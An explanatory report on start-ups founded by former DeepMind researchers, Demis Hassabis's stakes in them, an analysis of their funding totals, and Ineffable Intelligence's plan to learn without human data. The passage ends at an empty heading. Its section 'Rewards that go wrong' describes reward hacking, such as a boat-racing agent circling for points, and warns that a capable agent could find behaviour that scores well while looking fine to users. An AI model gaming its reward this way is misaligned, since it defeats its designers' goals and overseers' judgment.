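# Start-ups founded by former DeepMind researchers, and Demis Hassabis's investments in them

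## What the Financial Times reported in May 2026

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google has owned since 2014. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor*, published by the Financial Times on 19 May 2026, reported that Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was its chief executive at the time, had put his own money into Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with Google. He had also invested in companies started by former colleagues. According to the article, former DeepMind employees have founded more than a dozen companies since 2021, and these companies have raised at least $14 billion.

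### DeepMind from 2010 to 2023

Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind* (2014), he had been a child chess prodigy, co-designed the computer game *Theme Park* at 17, and earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London in 2009. The founders wanted to build general AI, meaning a system that could learn almost any task. In a memo to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis recalled that many people at the time thought this was science fiction. The laboratory became known for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Its programs learned old Atari video games this way, and in 2016 one of them, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go.

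Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and declined to state the price, so reports of it differ. The news agency AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited reports of between $400 million and $500 million. The Guardian first reported $400 million (£242 million), then changed it 35 minutes later to £400 million ($650 million). The Financial Times also uses £400 million. Jones, in *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind’s CEO and founder*, a retelling of the 2026 story for Sherwood News, gives about $400 million. The £400 million figure seems more reliable because The Guardian published it as a correction, though it still rests on newspaper reporting of a private deal.

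The sale to Google gave DeepMind a rich parent company, so its scientists could do long-term research without worrying much about revenue. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* draws on a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, who writes that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years, but Google kept DeepMind.

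In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other big AI group, the Brain team, and put Hassabis in charge of the new Google DeepMind. The Financial Times describes this as a merger of Google's research teams into a single unit, which is slightly too broad. Alba and Love (2023) reported for Bloomberg that only the Brain team moved out of Google Research, and AI News (2023) noted that Google Research continued as an independent division. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

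### What an angel investor buys

The Financial Times calls Hassabis an angel investor. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, uses the term for individuals who invest their own money in a business in return for shares. Angels often invest before or during the seed round, a young company's first large sale of shares to outside investors.

Each sale of shares implies a valuation, a price for the whole company. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new cash. FiBAN, a network of business angels, explains that a new investor's percentage is calculated from the post-money valuation.

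Suppose an angel investor pays £50,000 for 50,000 new shares, after which the company has a million shares in all. Each share cost £1, so the post-money valuation is £1 million and the angel owns 5%. A year later, a venture capital fund pays £4 million for 250,000 new shares, at £16 each. The company now has 1.25 million shares and a post-money valuation of £20 million. The angel still has 50,000 shares, but they now make up only 4% of the company, a fall in percentage called dilution. A diluted stake can still rise in value, as the angel's does here, from £50,000 to £800,000.

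The former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that sold $1.1 billion of shares in its seed round. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), an announcement from the company's lawyers, puts the post-money valuation at $5.1 billion. The pre-money valuation was therefore $4 billion, and the buyers together got a little over a fifth of the company. An angel investor who already held shares and bought no more would have seen their percentage shrink by about the same fraction.

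### The claims and their sources

The newspaper attributed its report of the Anthropic stake to "people familiar with the matter". Readers cannot tell how many people spoke, how they knew, or what they wanted from the story. The article includes neither a confirmation nor a denial from Hassabis or Anthropic. The report is probably right, since both could easily have denied a false claim, but no named source in the article confirms it. Semafor's summary said Hassabis "was reported to be" an early investor, whereas Jones stated it as fact in the headline and mentioned the unnamed people below. The detail that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers Hassabis a role model also comes from unnamed people.

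Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic as part of a partnership on cloud computing and AI. Google owns those shares, which are separate from any that Hassabis holds personally.

The company count and the $14 billion figure have a better basis. The newspaper took them from PitchBook and Dealroom, two commercial databases that track private companies and their fundraising, so another subscriber could try to reproduce them. That would take some guesswork, because the article contains neither a full list nor a rule for deciding who counts as a founder from DeepMind. It names AMI Labs, Cursive AI, Harvey, Latent Apps, Mistral, Orbital Materials, Recursive Superintelligence and Reflection AI, "among others". Elsewhere it mentions Ineffable, Suleyman's company Inflection AI, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Hassabis founded and runs. Isomorphic is an odd fit among these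 eleven companies, because Hassabis has not left DeepMind.

The newspaper gives no source for Hassabis's stakes in Inflection and Ineffable, or for a stake in Entrepreneurs First, an organisation that helps people start companies. There is a partial check on the Entrepreneurs First stake, because the organisation's co-founder Matt Clifford spoke to the newspaper on the record and was well placed to correct a mistake.

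Clifford is also the main source on Hassabis's influence. He said Hassabis has "a huge amount of soft power at Google and beyond" and called the capital available to his protégés "pretty striking". The other named source is Tantum Collins, a former DeepMind researcher and White House official. He and two other former DeepMind researchers are founding a start-up in King's Cross, the London district where Google has its new headquarters. Collins has not yet said publicly what the start-up will do. He said DeepMind had shown early on how to turn frontier research into a business, and praised Hassabis's discipline in choosing what to work on.

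Clifford and Collins know the subject well, but they also have reasons to be generous. Hassabis has put money into Clifford's organisation, and Collins is building a company that relies on its DeepMind pedigree. The newspaper did not quote any critics, or any investors who had turned down one of these companies.

Investors have been nearly as eager to fund people who never worked for Hassabis, which also weakens Clifford's explanation. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) lists Ineffable among the "neolabs", young companies that set out to do frontier AI research, alongside Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, which former leaders of OpenAI co-founded. DeepMind alumni would presumably have raised some of their money anyway. The evidence for influence inside Google is stronger. Google made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief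 technology officer, its chief AI architect in 2025, and in April 2026 it promoted Pushmeet Kohli, who had led research at DeepMind, to chief scientist of Google Cloud.

The article also includes a statement in which the company calls the alumni's ventures impressive and describes DeepMind experience as "a hallmark of deep expertise and high quality work". The quoted words do not mention Hassabis's investments.

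### Anthropic's origins and the date of the $3 billion

Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, came from OpenAI, so the company does not belong in the count of DeepMind alumni start-ups, and the money it has raised does not belong in the $14 billion. A hurried reader could mistake it for one of them because it was founded in 2021, the year the newspaper's count begins, and shares a headline with Hassabis.

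The Financial Times wrote on 19 May that Isomorphic and Ineffable had together raised more than $3 billion "in the past month", meaning since about 19 April. Ineffable announced its $1.1 billion on 27 April, the date of both Muvija M's Reuters report and the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. On 8 May, Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) reported that Isomorphic's round was still in advanced talks. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the $2.1 billion on 12 May.

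The total is $3.2 billion, so the newspaper's wording holds up. Anyone who assigns the whole sum to April misplaces about two-thirds of it.

These are announcement dates, and a company may issue shares before or after an announcement. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a page on a commercial site that repackages company records, lists share issues on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May. The page gives no amounts and carries a warning that its numbers may be inaccurate, so we can't tell from it when the cash arrived. But the three dates suggest that the round may not have happened in a single day.

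Two rounds announced fifteen days apart accounted for up to 23% of the money the alumni companies had raised since 2021, if the databases counted both in full. The same total calculated in early April would have been much smaller.

The article is least detailed on Hassabis's own investments, giving no size or date for any of them beyond calling the Anthropic stake early. Kahn dates Ineffable's incorporation to November 2025, which leaves roughly six months in which Hassabis could have bought his stake before the story appeared. He was running Google DeepMind throughout that period. The missing sizes matter more than the missing dates. At the $900 billion valuation the newspaper gave for Anthropic, a 0.001% holding would be worth $9 million and a 0.1% holding would be worth $900 million, and the article contains nothing to indicate which is closer to the value of his stake.

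Four points remain in dispute even if every claim in the article is true. Hassabis may have had a conflict of interest, since he directed Google's AI research while owning part of a rival and part of a company that recruits from his old laboratory. Google DeepMind may be losing people it needs, or the departures may be normal turnover for a successful laboratory. Britain has put public money into both Ineffable and Isomorphic, but it is unclear how much of the benefit will stay in the country. Investors valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion when it was about five months old, which may have been a reasonable price for rare talent or a very high one based on a famous name.

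## Which companies count, and how the $14 billion adds up

Jacob Houlberg, co-founder of the data firm Evertrace, describes DeepMind as "compounding into a founder factory" in Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months*. He compares it with Klarna and Spotify, two Swedish companies whose former staff started many others. Houlberg's reasons, reported by Chandler (2026) in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, are that DeepMind combines frontier research, very good people and an ambitious culture, and that few companies of its size have produced so many influential AI start-ups. If Houlberg is right, the $14 billion is a rough measure of how much DeepMind helps the people who work there.

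But "DeepMind alumni start-up" may be too loose a label to show this. It covers Ineffable, whose founder David Silver led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning and left to continue working in the same field. It also covers Harvey, a legal software company with one co-founder who worked at DeepMind for about a year and left roughly four years before Harvey was founded. Investors might well have backed Harvey even if he had never worked at DeepMind. The dispute is mostly about who counts as a founder from DeepMind, and the total depends heavily on the answer.

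### The eleven named companies

The table covers the companies the Financial Times named. The article's "Latent Apps" is probably Latent Labs, which Simon Kohl started after leading a team on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The sums are minimums and include loans.

| Company | Link to DeepMind | What it makes | Raised by 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch, senior research scientist | Language models, many of them free to download, and a chatbot | $4.01bn |
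| Isomorphic Labs | Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time | Drugs designed with AI | $2.70bn |
| Reflection AI | Former colleagues of Silver who worked on AlphaGo and its successors | AI models, with superintelligence as the stated aim | $2.00bn |
| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind; Karén Simonyan, principal research scientist | Conversational language models, including the chatbot Pi | $1.30bn |
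| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, head of reinforcement learning research | AI that learns by reinforcement learning | $1.10bn |
| AMI Labs | Saining Xie, scientist | World models, which simulate how the physical world behaves | $1.03bn |
| Harvey | Gabe Pereyra, research scientist | Software for lawyers | $1.02bn |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Tim Rocktäschel, principal scientist | AI meant to learn by itself | $0.50bn |
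| Cursive | Olivier Hénaff, scientist | Foundation models, the general models on which other products run | No figure |
| Orbital Materials | Jonathan Godwin, senior research engineer | Models for developing new materials | No figure |
| Latent Labs | Simon Kohl, AlphaFold team lead | Generative AI for biology | No figure |
| **Total** | | | **$13.66bn** |

The job titles come mainly from Tech.eu, Chandler and *DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate*, a 2023 article on alumni companies. Fortune (2026) is the source for Reflection's founders, who worked with Silver on the game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero.

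These companies' links to DeepMind vary a lot in strength. Mensch, who runs Mistral, was still a DeepMind scientist a few months before its first funding round, according to Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups. His two co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, were researchers at Meta (Fortune, 2025), so it is about as fair to link Mistral to Meta as to DeepMind.

Pereyra's link to DeepMind is weaker. His profile on Harvey's website, *Gabe Pereyra*, mentions jobs at DeepMind and Meta. Stanford Law School's profile, also titled *Gabe Pereyra*, mentions "Meta and Google", which is consistent because Google owns DeepMind, and adds that DeepMind funded his doctoral studies. According to The Org, a site that collects career histories, he became a research scientist at DeepMind in 2017, founded a start-up in 2018, joined another company's founding team in 2020, and both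 worked at Meta and co-founded Harvey in 2022.

The Financial Times seems to have counted any company with at least one former DeepMind scientist among its founders, but not companies where only employees had worked there. Its list of alumni companies leaves out Cusp.ai, a Cambridge company that searches for new materials. The newspaper reported that about a third of Cusp.ai's staff had worked at DeepMind or Isomorphic, but that the founders had not.

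### Adding up the rounds

Mistral has the largest and most complicated total. Its lawyers list four rounds: €105 million in June 2023, €385 million that December, €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025 (Orrick, 2025). The French public bank Caisse des Dépôts gives the same figure for the last round in *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). The startups.one.gob.es database page *Mistral AI* shows another €15 million that the lawyers leave out. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026).

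SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI raises $2B led by semiconductor equipment maker ASML* (2025) converts the 2024 round to $640 million and the 2025 round to about $2 billion. *DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate* gives $113 million for the first round. At that round's exchange rate, the €385 million and the €15 million would add about $430 million, bringing the total to roughly $4 billion, including the bank loan. Without the loan, the total is close to Chandler's figure of $3.1 billion for Mistral.

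Harvey has raised "more than $1 billion" in total, according to the company's announcement of its March 2026 round (Harvey, 2026). Its funding since February 2025 alone adds up to about $1.02 billion. The first round in that period was for $300 million, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Legal AI startup Harvey lands fresh $300 million in Sequoia-led round*. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey raises $160m at $8bn valuation + launches Shared Spaces* (2025) lists that round and two more from the same year, of $300 million and $160 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI-focused legal startup Harvey raises $160M to expand platform capabilities* (2025) reports about $58 million more from the investment firm EQT. The March 2026 round added $200 million. The true total is higher, because Harvey also raised money before February 2025.

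The other figures are simpler:

- Inflection announced $1.3 billion in June 2023, in a round that Microsoft and Nvidia led.
- AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.
- Recursive raised $500 million in April 2026, and Google's own venture capital arm led the round.
- Isomorphic's $2.7 billion combines its May 2026 round with the "over $600 million" that Chandler says it had raised earlier.
- Press reports put Reflection's October 2025 round at $2 billion. This is the least well documented of the large entries, and without it the total would fall to $11.7 billion.

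Tech.eu and *DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate* describe Cursive, Orbital Materials and Latent Labs but don't give the amount each company had raised. If each had raised $50 million, together they would add about 1% to the $14 billion total.

So the named companies had raised about $13.7 billion, a little short of the newspaper's "at least $14 billion". The newspaper said its list was incomplete, and two other companies would make up the difference. Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor and former DeepMind scientist, co-founded Humans&, which raised $480 million in early 2026, according to Tech.eu. Four former DeepMind scientists founded H, a Paris company that raised $220 million in 2024. Adding these two brings the total to about $14.4 billion and the number of companies to thirteen, consistent with the newspaper's "more than a dozen". The newspaper's databases may have included a different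 set of companies, but its figure looks sound by its own generous criteria.

Chandler, writing six days before the Financial Times, put the funding of European DeepMind offshoots at "well over $5 billion". The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks, because Chandler left out American companies such as Harvey and counted Isomorphic at its old total, even though the company had announced $2.1 billion the day before.

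### What happens under stricter rules

| Which money counts | Total |
|---|---|
| All the money in the first table | $13.7bn |
| Leave out Isomorphic | $11.0bn |
| Leave out companies led by people from elsewhere | $11.1bn |
| Leave out Mistral's debt | $12.7bn |
| Leave out all of these | $7.4bn |
| Leave out Mistral's shares as well | $4.4bn |

Isomorphic does not belong in a total for start-ups founded by people who left DeepMind, because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026), an automated census of companies from the big AI laboratories, excludes it as a subsidiary that Alphabet created. The case for including it is that it grew out of AlphaFold and that an outside investor, Thrive Capital, led its 2026 round (Fortune, 2026). It should probably count in a total meant to measure how much commercial value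 DeepMind's research has produced.

Three companies drop out if the leading figure has to come from DeepMind. AMI Labs is led by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief scientist. Xie's work led to the diffusion transformer, a design that many image and video generators now use, but investors are unlikely to have put in a billion dollars mainly because of where he used to work. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, is a former lawyer. Recursive is a closer call, since Rocktäschel was a principal scientist at DeepMind, but his co-founder Richard Socher was chief scientist at Salesforce and is at least as well known to investors. Keenable lists Recursive under Meta, so the same company can be attributed to three laboratories.

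This rule undercounts technical co-founders. A company can depend on a scientist who does not run it, and Rocktäschel's research may be most of what Recursive has to sell. The rule works better as a measure of how much money followed DeepMind people in particular, because it excludes companies where investors had another famous person to back.

Debt is a smaller matter, at just under $1 billion. Citing the Financial Times, *Mistral AI raises €600 million needed to realise AI ambitions* (van Best, 2024) splits the 2024 round into €468 million of shares and €132 million of debt. The Next Web was therefore wrong to call the 2026 bank loan Mistral's first. A bank that lends against a data centre earns interest but no share of the profits, so it has less reason to consider the founders' pedigree. Databases also treat loans differently. The startups.one.gob.es page lists the €132 million but excludes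 it from its €973 million total. If PitchBook and Dealroom also left out loans, the newspaper must have counted more companies than it named, or more of their early rounds.

These exclusions reduce the total to $7.4 billion, a little over half the original figure. Four companies remain, and Mistral accounts for about two-fifths of the money. Requiring most of a company's founders to have worked at DeepMind would also exclude Mistral, leaving $4.4 billion for Reflection, Inflection and Ineffable.

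Under the stricter rules, the total is still $4.4 billion, which is a lot of money for three young companies. But the $14 billion is a poor measure of what a DeepMind career is worth, because at least $6 billion of it consisted of loans, went to a company that Google's parent owns, or went to companies with prominent leaders from outside DeepMind.

### How Evertrace got to 112

Houlberg's claim is about the number of founders more than the money, so it could hold however the money is counted. Evertrace found 112 alumni who, over 18 months, had started a company or seemed to be starting one. It drew on public sources including patents, research grants and Companies House, the British company register.

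Tech.eu reports that 38 of the 112 had started a company. The other 74 had moved into "stealth" roles, meaning they appeared to be building something they had not yet described in public. Tech.eu cautioned that it had not fully established whether each role was at a new start-up. Some surely are, since the 74 include Edward Hughes, a well-known reinforcement learning researcher, and people like him have little trouble finding backers. But a person can also call their role "stealth" while looking for an idea or between jobs.

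A second problem is that Tech.eu seems to count each person as a separate start-up. It breaks down "112 new startups" by country, and the national figures add up to exactly 112, the same as the number of people. The company Tantum Collins started with two co-founders could therefore be counted three times. Because co-founders may share a company, the 38 people who had started companies may also have started fewer than 38.

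Evertrace also interprets "alumnus" broadly. Three of the British founders in Tech.eu's article had been interns at DeepMind. Angelos Chionis, who founded a legal AI company in Paris, had been a consultant. Ann-Kristin Balve, who co-founded the Munich defence company Omnisent, had received a scholarship from DeepMind. Chandler calls Balve a "former DeepMind researcher", but Tech.eu's description is more specific and probably right.

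Chandler's article inflates the headline number in the same way. Chandler writes that all 112 had "launched a startup" since the second quarter of 2025, or in about a year, which suggests two new companies a week. According to Tech.eu, 38 people had started companies in a year and a half, or about one every two weeks.

The 2023 merger probably also widened the pool, since anyone from the Brain team who left later can call themselves a DeepMind alumnus. Tech.eu's examples include a scientist and an engineering lead who worked on Gemini, Google's main family of models. They may have had little to do with the London laboratory Hassabis built, whose culture is supposed to explain why so many of its alumni start companies.

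Evertrace left out Wojciech Czarnecki, a senior DeepMind researcher who had become Ineffable's chief scientific officer, because he was not a founder. In September 2026, when the company was about ten months old, Ineffable gave him and five other people the title of cofounder, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). He now counts because of the new title, though his job is the same.

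### Why "more than a dozen" can also be right

The Financial Times counted companies, while Evertrace counted people, most of whom had no publicly named company. Someone who left DeepMind in January 2026 to work on an unannounced project would be in Evertrace's data but probably not in PitchBook's. Both figures can therefore be right even though one is nine times the other.

"More than a dozen" is low, even as a count of companies. In 2024 Sifted listed twelve start-ups that DeepMind alumni had founded in Europe, eleven of them in 2021 or later. Its rules were stricter than Evertrace's, excluding interns and non-profits. Only Mistral is also among the companies the Financial Times named, so the two lists together contain 21 companies founded since 2021. That total excludes Humans& and the founders Evertrace found later.

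The newspaper presumably had bigger companies in mind, since it described those on its list as "well-funded". Most of the companies on Sifted's list were tiny. Apart from Mistral and H, nine had started since 2021, and the seven that disclosed their funding had raised a total of about $36 million. They included a maker of heat pump controllers, a video games studio and a Prague company that uses reinforcement learning to trade shares and other assets. Adding the seven would raise the $14 billion total by about 0.25%.

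*DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate*, citing Business Insider, reported in 2023 that nearly 200 former employees had founded or joined start-ups. This count is even looser, because most of those people joined start-ups rather than founding them.

Houlberg told Chandler that the alumni were pushing AI into particular industries and were not producing "a wave of generic foundation-model startups". Evertrace's own data support this only partly, since it classes 70 of the 112 companies as mainly working on core AI. The funding figures support it even less. Mistral, Reflection, Inflection, Ineffable, AMI Labs and Recursive all set out to build some kind of general AI system, and they account for almost three-quarters of the total in the first table. DeepMind alumni may be founding many small specialised companies, but investors have put most of their money into a few very ambitious laboratories.

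Houlberg's argument doesn't account for the share of former DeepMind staff who have founded companies. Dozens of founders would be remarkable from a laboratory with a few hundred former staff, but much less so from one with many thousands, and neither Tech.eu nor Chandler says how many people have left DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. Keenable found 51 companies from the big AI laboratories that had each raised more than $10 million, about $74 billion in all, with former OpenAI staff in the lead. Keenable warns that its automated search may contain errors, so the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that DeepMind is one of several productive sources of founders. "Founder factory" is a fair description of DeepMind if it isn't taken to mean that DeepMind is unique.

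### New rounds and new companies since May 2026

The $14 billion is already out of date. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion round, led by Samsung Electronics, at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, dates the news to 8 September. The next day Harvey announced $550 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, calculated that the company had raised more than $1.5 billion since 2022. Keenable puts Recursive's total funding at $650 million by early September, $150 million more than Chandler reported in May.

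At the exchange rate of Mistral's 2025 round, €3 billion is about $3.5 billion. These additions take the total for the eleven companies to roughly $17.9 billion. The total that excludes Isomorphic, outside leaders and debt rises from $7.4 billion to about $11 billion, entirely because of Mistral.

Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball founded Emulate in Britain in August 2026. All three had worked on world models at DeepMind, and Parker-Holder was one of the main researchers on Genie 3, which turns a written description into a 3D environment that users can explore. A good enough world model could let robots and software agents practise cheaply, and could also generate games. On 17 September, Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that the company was in advanced talks over a seed round of up to $700 million.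 The venture capital firms Index Ventures and Lightspeed were to lead it.

According to Dina, the Financial Times reported a pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion for Emulate, while Bloomberg reported $3 billion. Adding $700 million of new cash to $3 billion gives $3.7 billion, so both may have heard the same terms, and one may have mistaken the post-money figure for the pre-money one. The parties had not agreed terms at that point, and the $17.9 billion includes nothing for Emulate. If the round closes, the company will meet even the strictest rule above, because every founder went straight from DeepMind into the same line of work.

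Metis Reasoning is a more mixed case because only one of its four founders came from DeepMind. Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and launched the company in London in October. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, describes Graepel's three co-founders as a technology and biotech entrepreneur, a robotics expert who worked at Boeing, and the head of AI at Cambridge Consultants. The team has twelve people.

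Metis criticizes large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, for storing knowledge in billions of numerical weights, where nobody can look up a fact or correct it. These models can write out their reasoning step by step, but the company argues that the written steps often don't reflect how the model reached its answer. Metis wants to separate knowledge from reasoning. Its system would keep an explicit record of its knowledge and level of certainty, and a separate part would add a new claim only when the evidence supported it. The system would then choose the next step expected to reduce its uncertainty most.

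Graepel calls this a generalisation of AlphaGo. In the match against Lee Sedol, the program played a move that its neural network estimated a human expert would choose about once in 10,000 times. It found the move by searching ahead and evaluating the positions that would follow. The analogy is limited because Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can always find out whether a line of play worked. In medicine or engineering, the evidence is often incomplete or wrong, and deciding what it supports is most of the difficulty.

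Graepel told Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, that a prototype could already reason about scientific problems at doctoral level, and that scientists connected to the founders' biotech ventures had tested it. He expected a version to be ready for outside testing within three to six months. Metis had published no independent benchmarks at its launch. Butcher understood that it was raising a large round but gave no amount, so Metis, like Emulate, is on the list but isn't included in the funding total.

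## Ineffable Intelligence and learning without human data

Ineffable Intelligence plans to build a "superlearner", an AI that would learn everything from its own experience, starting with basic movement and eventually, the company hopes, producing new science. Chatbots begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of human writing. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia Capital, one of the two lead investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company will use no pre-training and no human data. They call the bet "genuinely contrarian", which is fair because the best-known AI models all start from human text.

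### Reinforcement learning in a three-square corridor

In reinforcement learning, the system that learns is called the agent. At each step, it starts in some state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and ends up in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than immediate ones.

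Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three squares, with a charger in square 3. The state is the robot's current square, and the possible actions are moving left and moving right. Reaching the charger earns 10 points and ends the attempt. No other move earns points, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

At first the robot records a value of 0 for every move and wanders at random. After each move it calculates a target, which is the reward it just received plus 90% of the highest value recorded for any move from its new square. It then shifts the value it had recorded for the move it just made halfway towards the target. The table shows what happens if the robot starts in square 1 and, by chance, goes right twice on each attempt.

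| Attempt | Value of going right from square 1 | Value of going right from square 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many | 9 | 10 |

On the first attempt, only the move into the charger gains any value. On the second, the robot moves from square 1 to a square that now has a move worth 5, so the target for the move from square 1 is 4.5 and its estimate rises to 2.25. Value gradually spreads back to the earlier moves that led to the reward. A good policy is to pick the move with the highest value, while occasionally trying others in case one is better.

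### How AlphaZero learned without human games

Chess has far too many positions for a table like this. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which used a neural network to estimate the values instead. For any position, the network produced a probability for each legal move, which served as a rough policy, and a value between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win.

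AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and an untrained network. Before each move it ran about 800 short simulations of how the game might continue, mostly following moves the network rated highly. This search usually found a better move than the network would have picked without it. AlphaZero played both sides until the game ended, then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the player who had won. Each improvement to the network also improved the next search, which then produced better moves for training.

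To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Communications of the ACM noted in an interview with Silver that a later program, MuZero, was not even given the rules. MuZero learned its own model of how each game worked and used it to search ahead.

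The AlphaZero paper has thirteen authors, including Hassabis and three people who later co-founded Inflection, Reflection and Metis. Of the companies its authors have founded, Ineffable has stayed closest to AlphaZero's method.

### Silver and Sutton's case against human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue for returning to this approach. Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning and supervised Silver's doctorate. Silver was still at DeepMind when the paper came out, and he made the same case in *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast.

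Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained to imitate people can become roughly as good as people but will struggle to go further. In their example, an AI trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think an AI would have to do the same.

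They also object to how people reward language models. A human rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so an answer that looks wrong but works will get a low score. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of move 37, an improbable move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought it was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to winning. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an answer's consequences. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a recipe assistant from whether somebody enjoyed the cake.

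"Welcome to the Era of Experience" is more moderate than Ineffable. It predicts that experience will outgrow human data, but does not propose discarding that data. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, which started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. You can accept nearly everything in the paper and still doubt that Ineffable should start without human data.

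For that stronger claim, Huang and Lin rely on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. They write that learning purely from self-play raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. On that scale, a player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. But *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, also reports a rating of 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which used the same improved learning method but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Most of the gain therefore came while human data was still in use, and dropping it probably accounts for at most about 330 points.

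Silver's record on harder tasks is less encouraging. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the video game *StarCraft II*, outranked 99.8% of human players in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports that the program first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and that versions trained without human data played far worse. *StarCraft II* has so many possible actions that an agent acting at random almost never does anything useful.

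Lightspeed, the other lead investor, describes Silver's career in *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) as a steady removal of human knowledge from AI. The article's list of his systems leaves out AlphaStar and ends with AlphaProof, which relied on human proofs. Learning without human data has worked extremely well in board games, but Silver's colleagues went back to human data for the larger problems that AlphaStar and AlphaProof tackled.

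### Rewards that go wrong

AlphaZero could be scored by whether it won its games. Most useful work has no such score, and an agent can exploit a badly chosen one. Suppose the corridor's designer wants to encourage progress and adds 3 points every time the robot enters square 2. From square 1, going straight to the charger is worth 12 points after the discount for delay, but shuffling between squares 1 and 2 forever is worth about 15.8, so a well-trained robot will shuffle and never charge itself.

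Writing for OpenAI, Clark and Amodei (2016) described a real case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. Their agent played a boat-racing game in which it received points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire but scoring about 20% more than human players.

Silver and Sutton reply that designers do not have to write one fixed formula for the reward. A second neural network could combine many measurements into a reward, and users could correct it when they disliked the results. If a factory's AI started making far too many paperclips, people would complain and the reward would change. This would probably help with mistakes that people notice in time. But it makes the reward depend on human judgment again, and a very capable agent would be better than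 the boat at finding behaviour that scores well and looks fine to users.

Ineffable could instead use very simple goals and hope that complicated abilities develop in pursuit of them. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues at the investment firm EQT Ventures point out that evolution rewarded only survival and still produced minds capable of mathematics. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the approach is impossible in principle, but it is weaker support for a business plan, because evolution took billions of years and, as far as we know, produced mathematicians in only one species.

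### Simulated worlds

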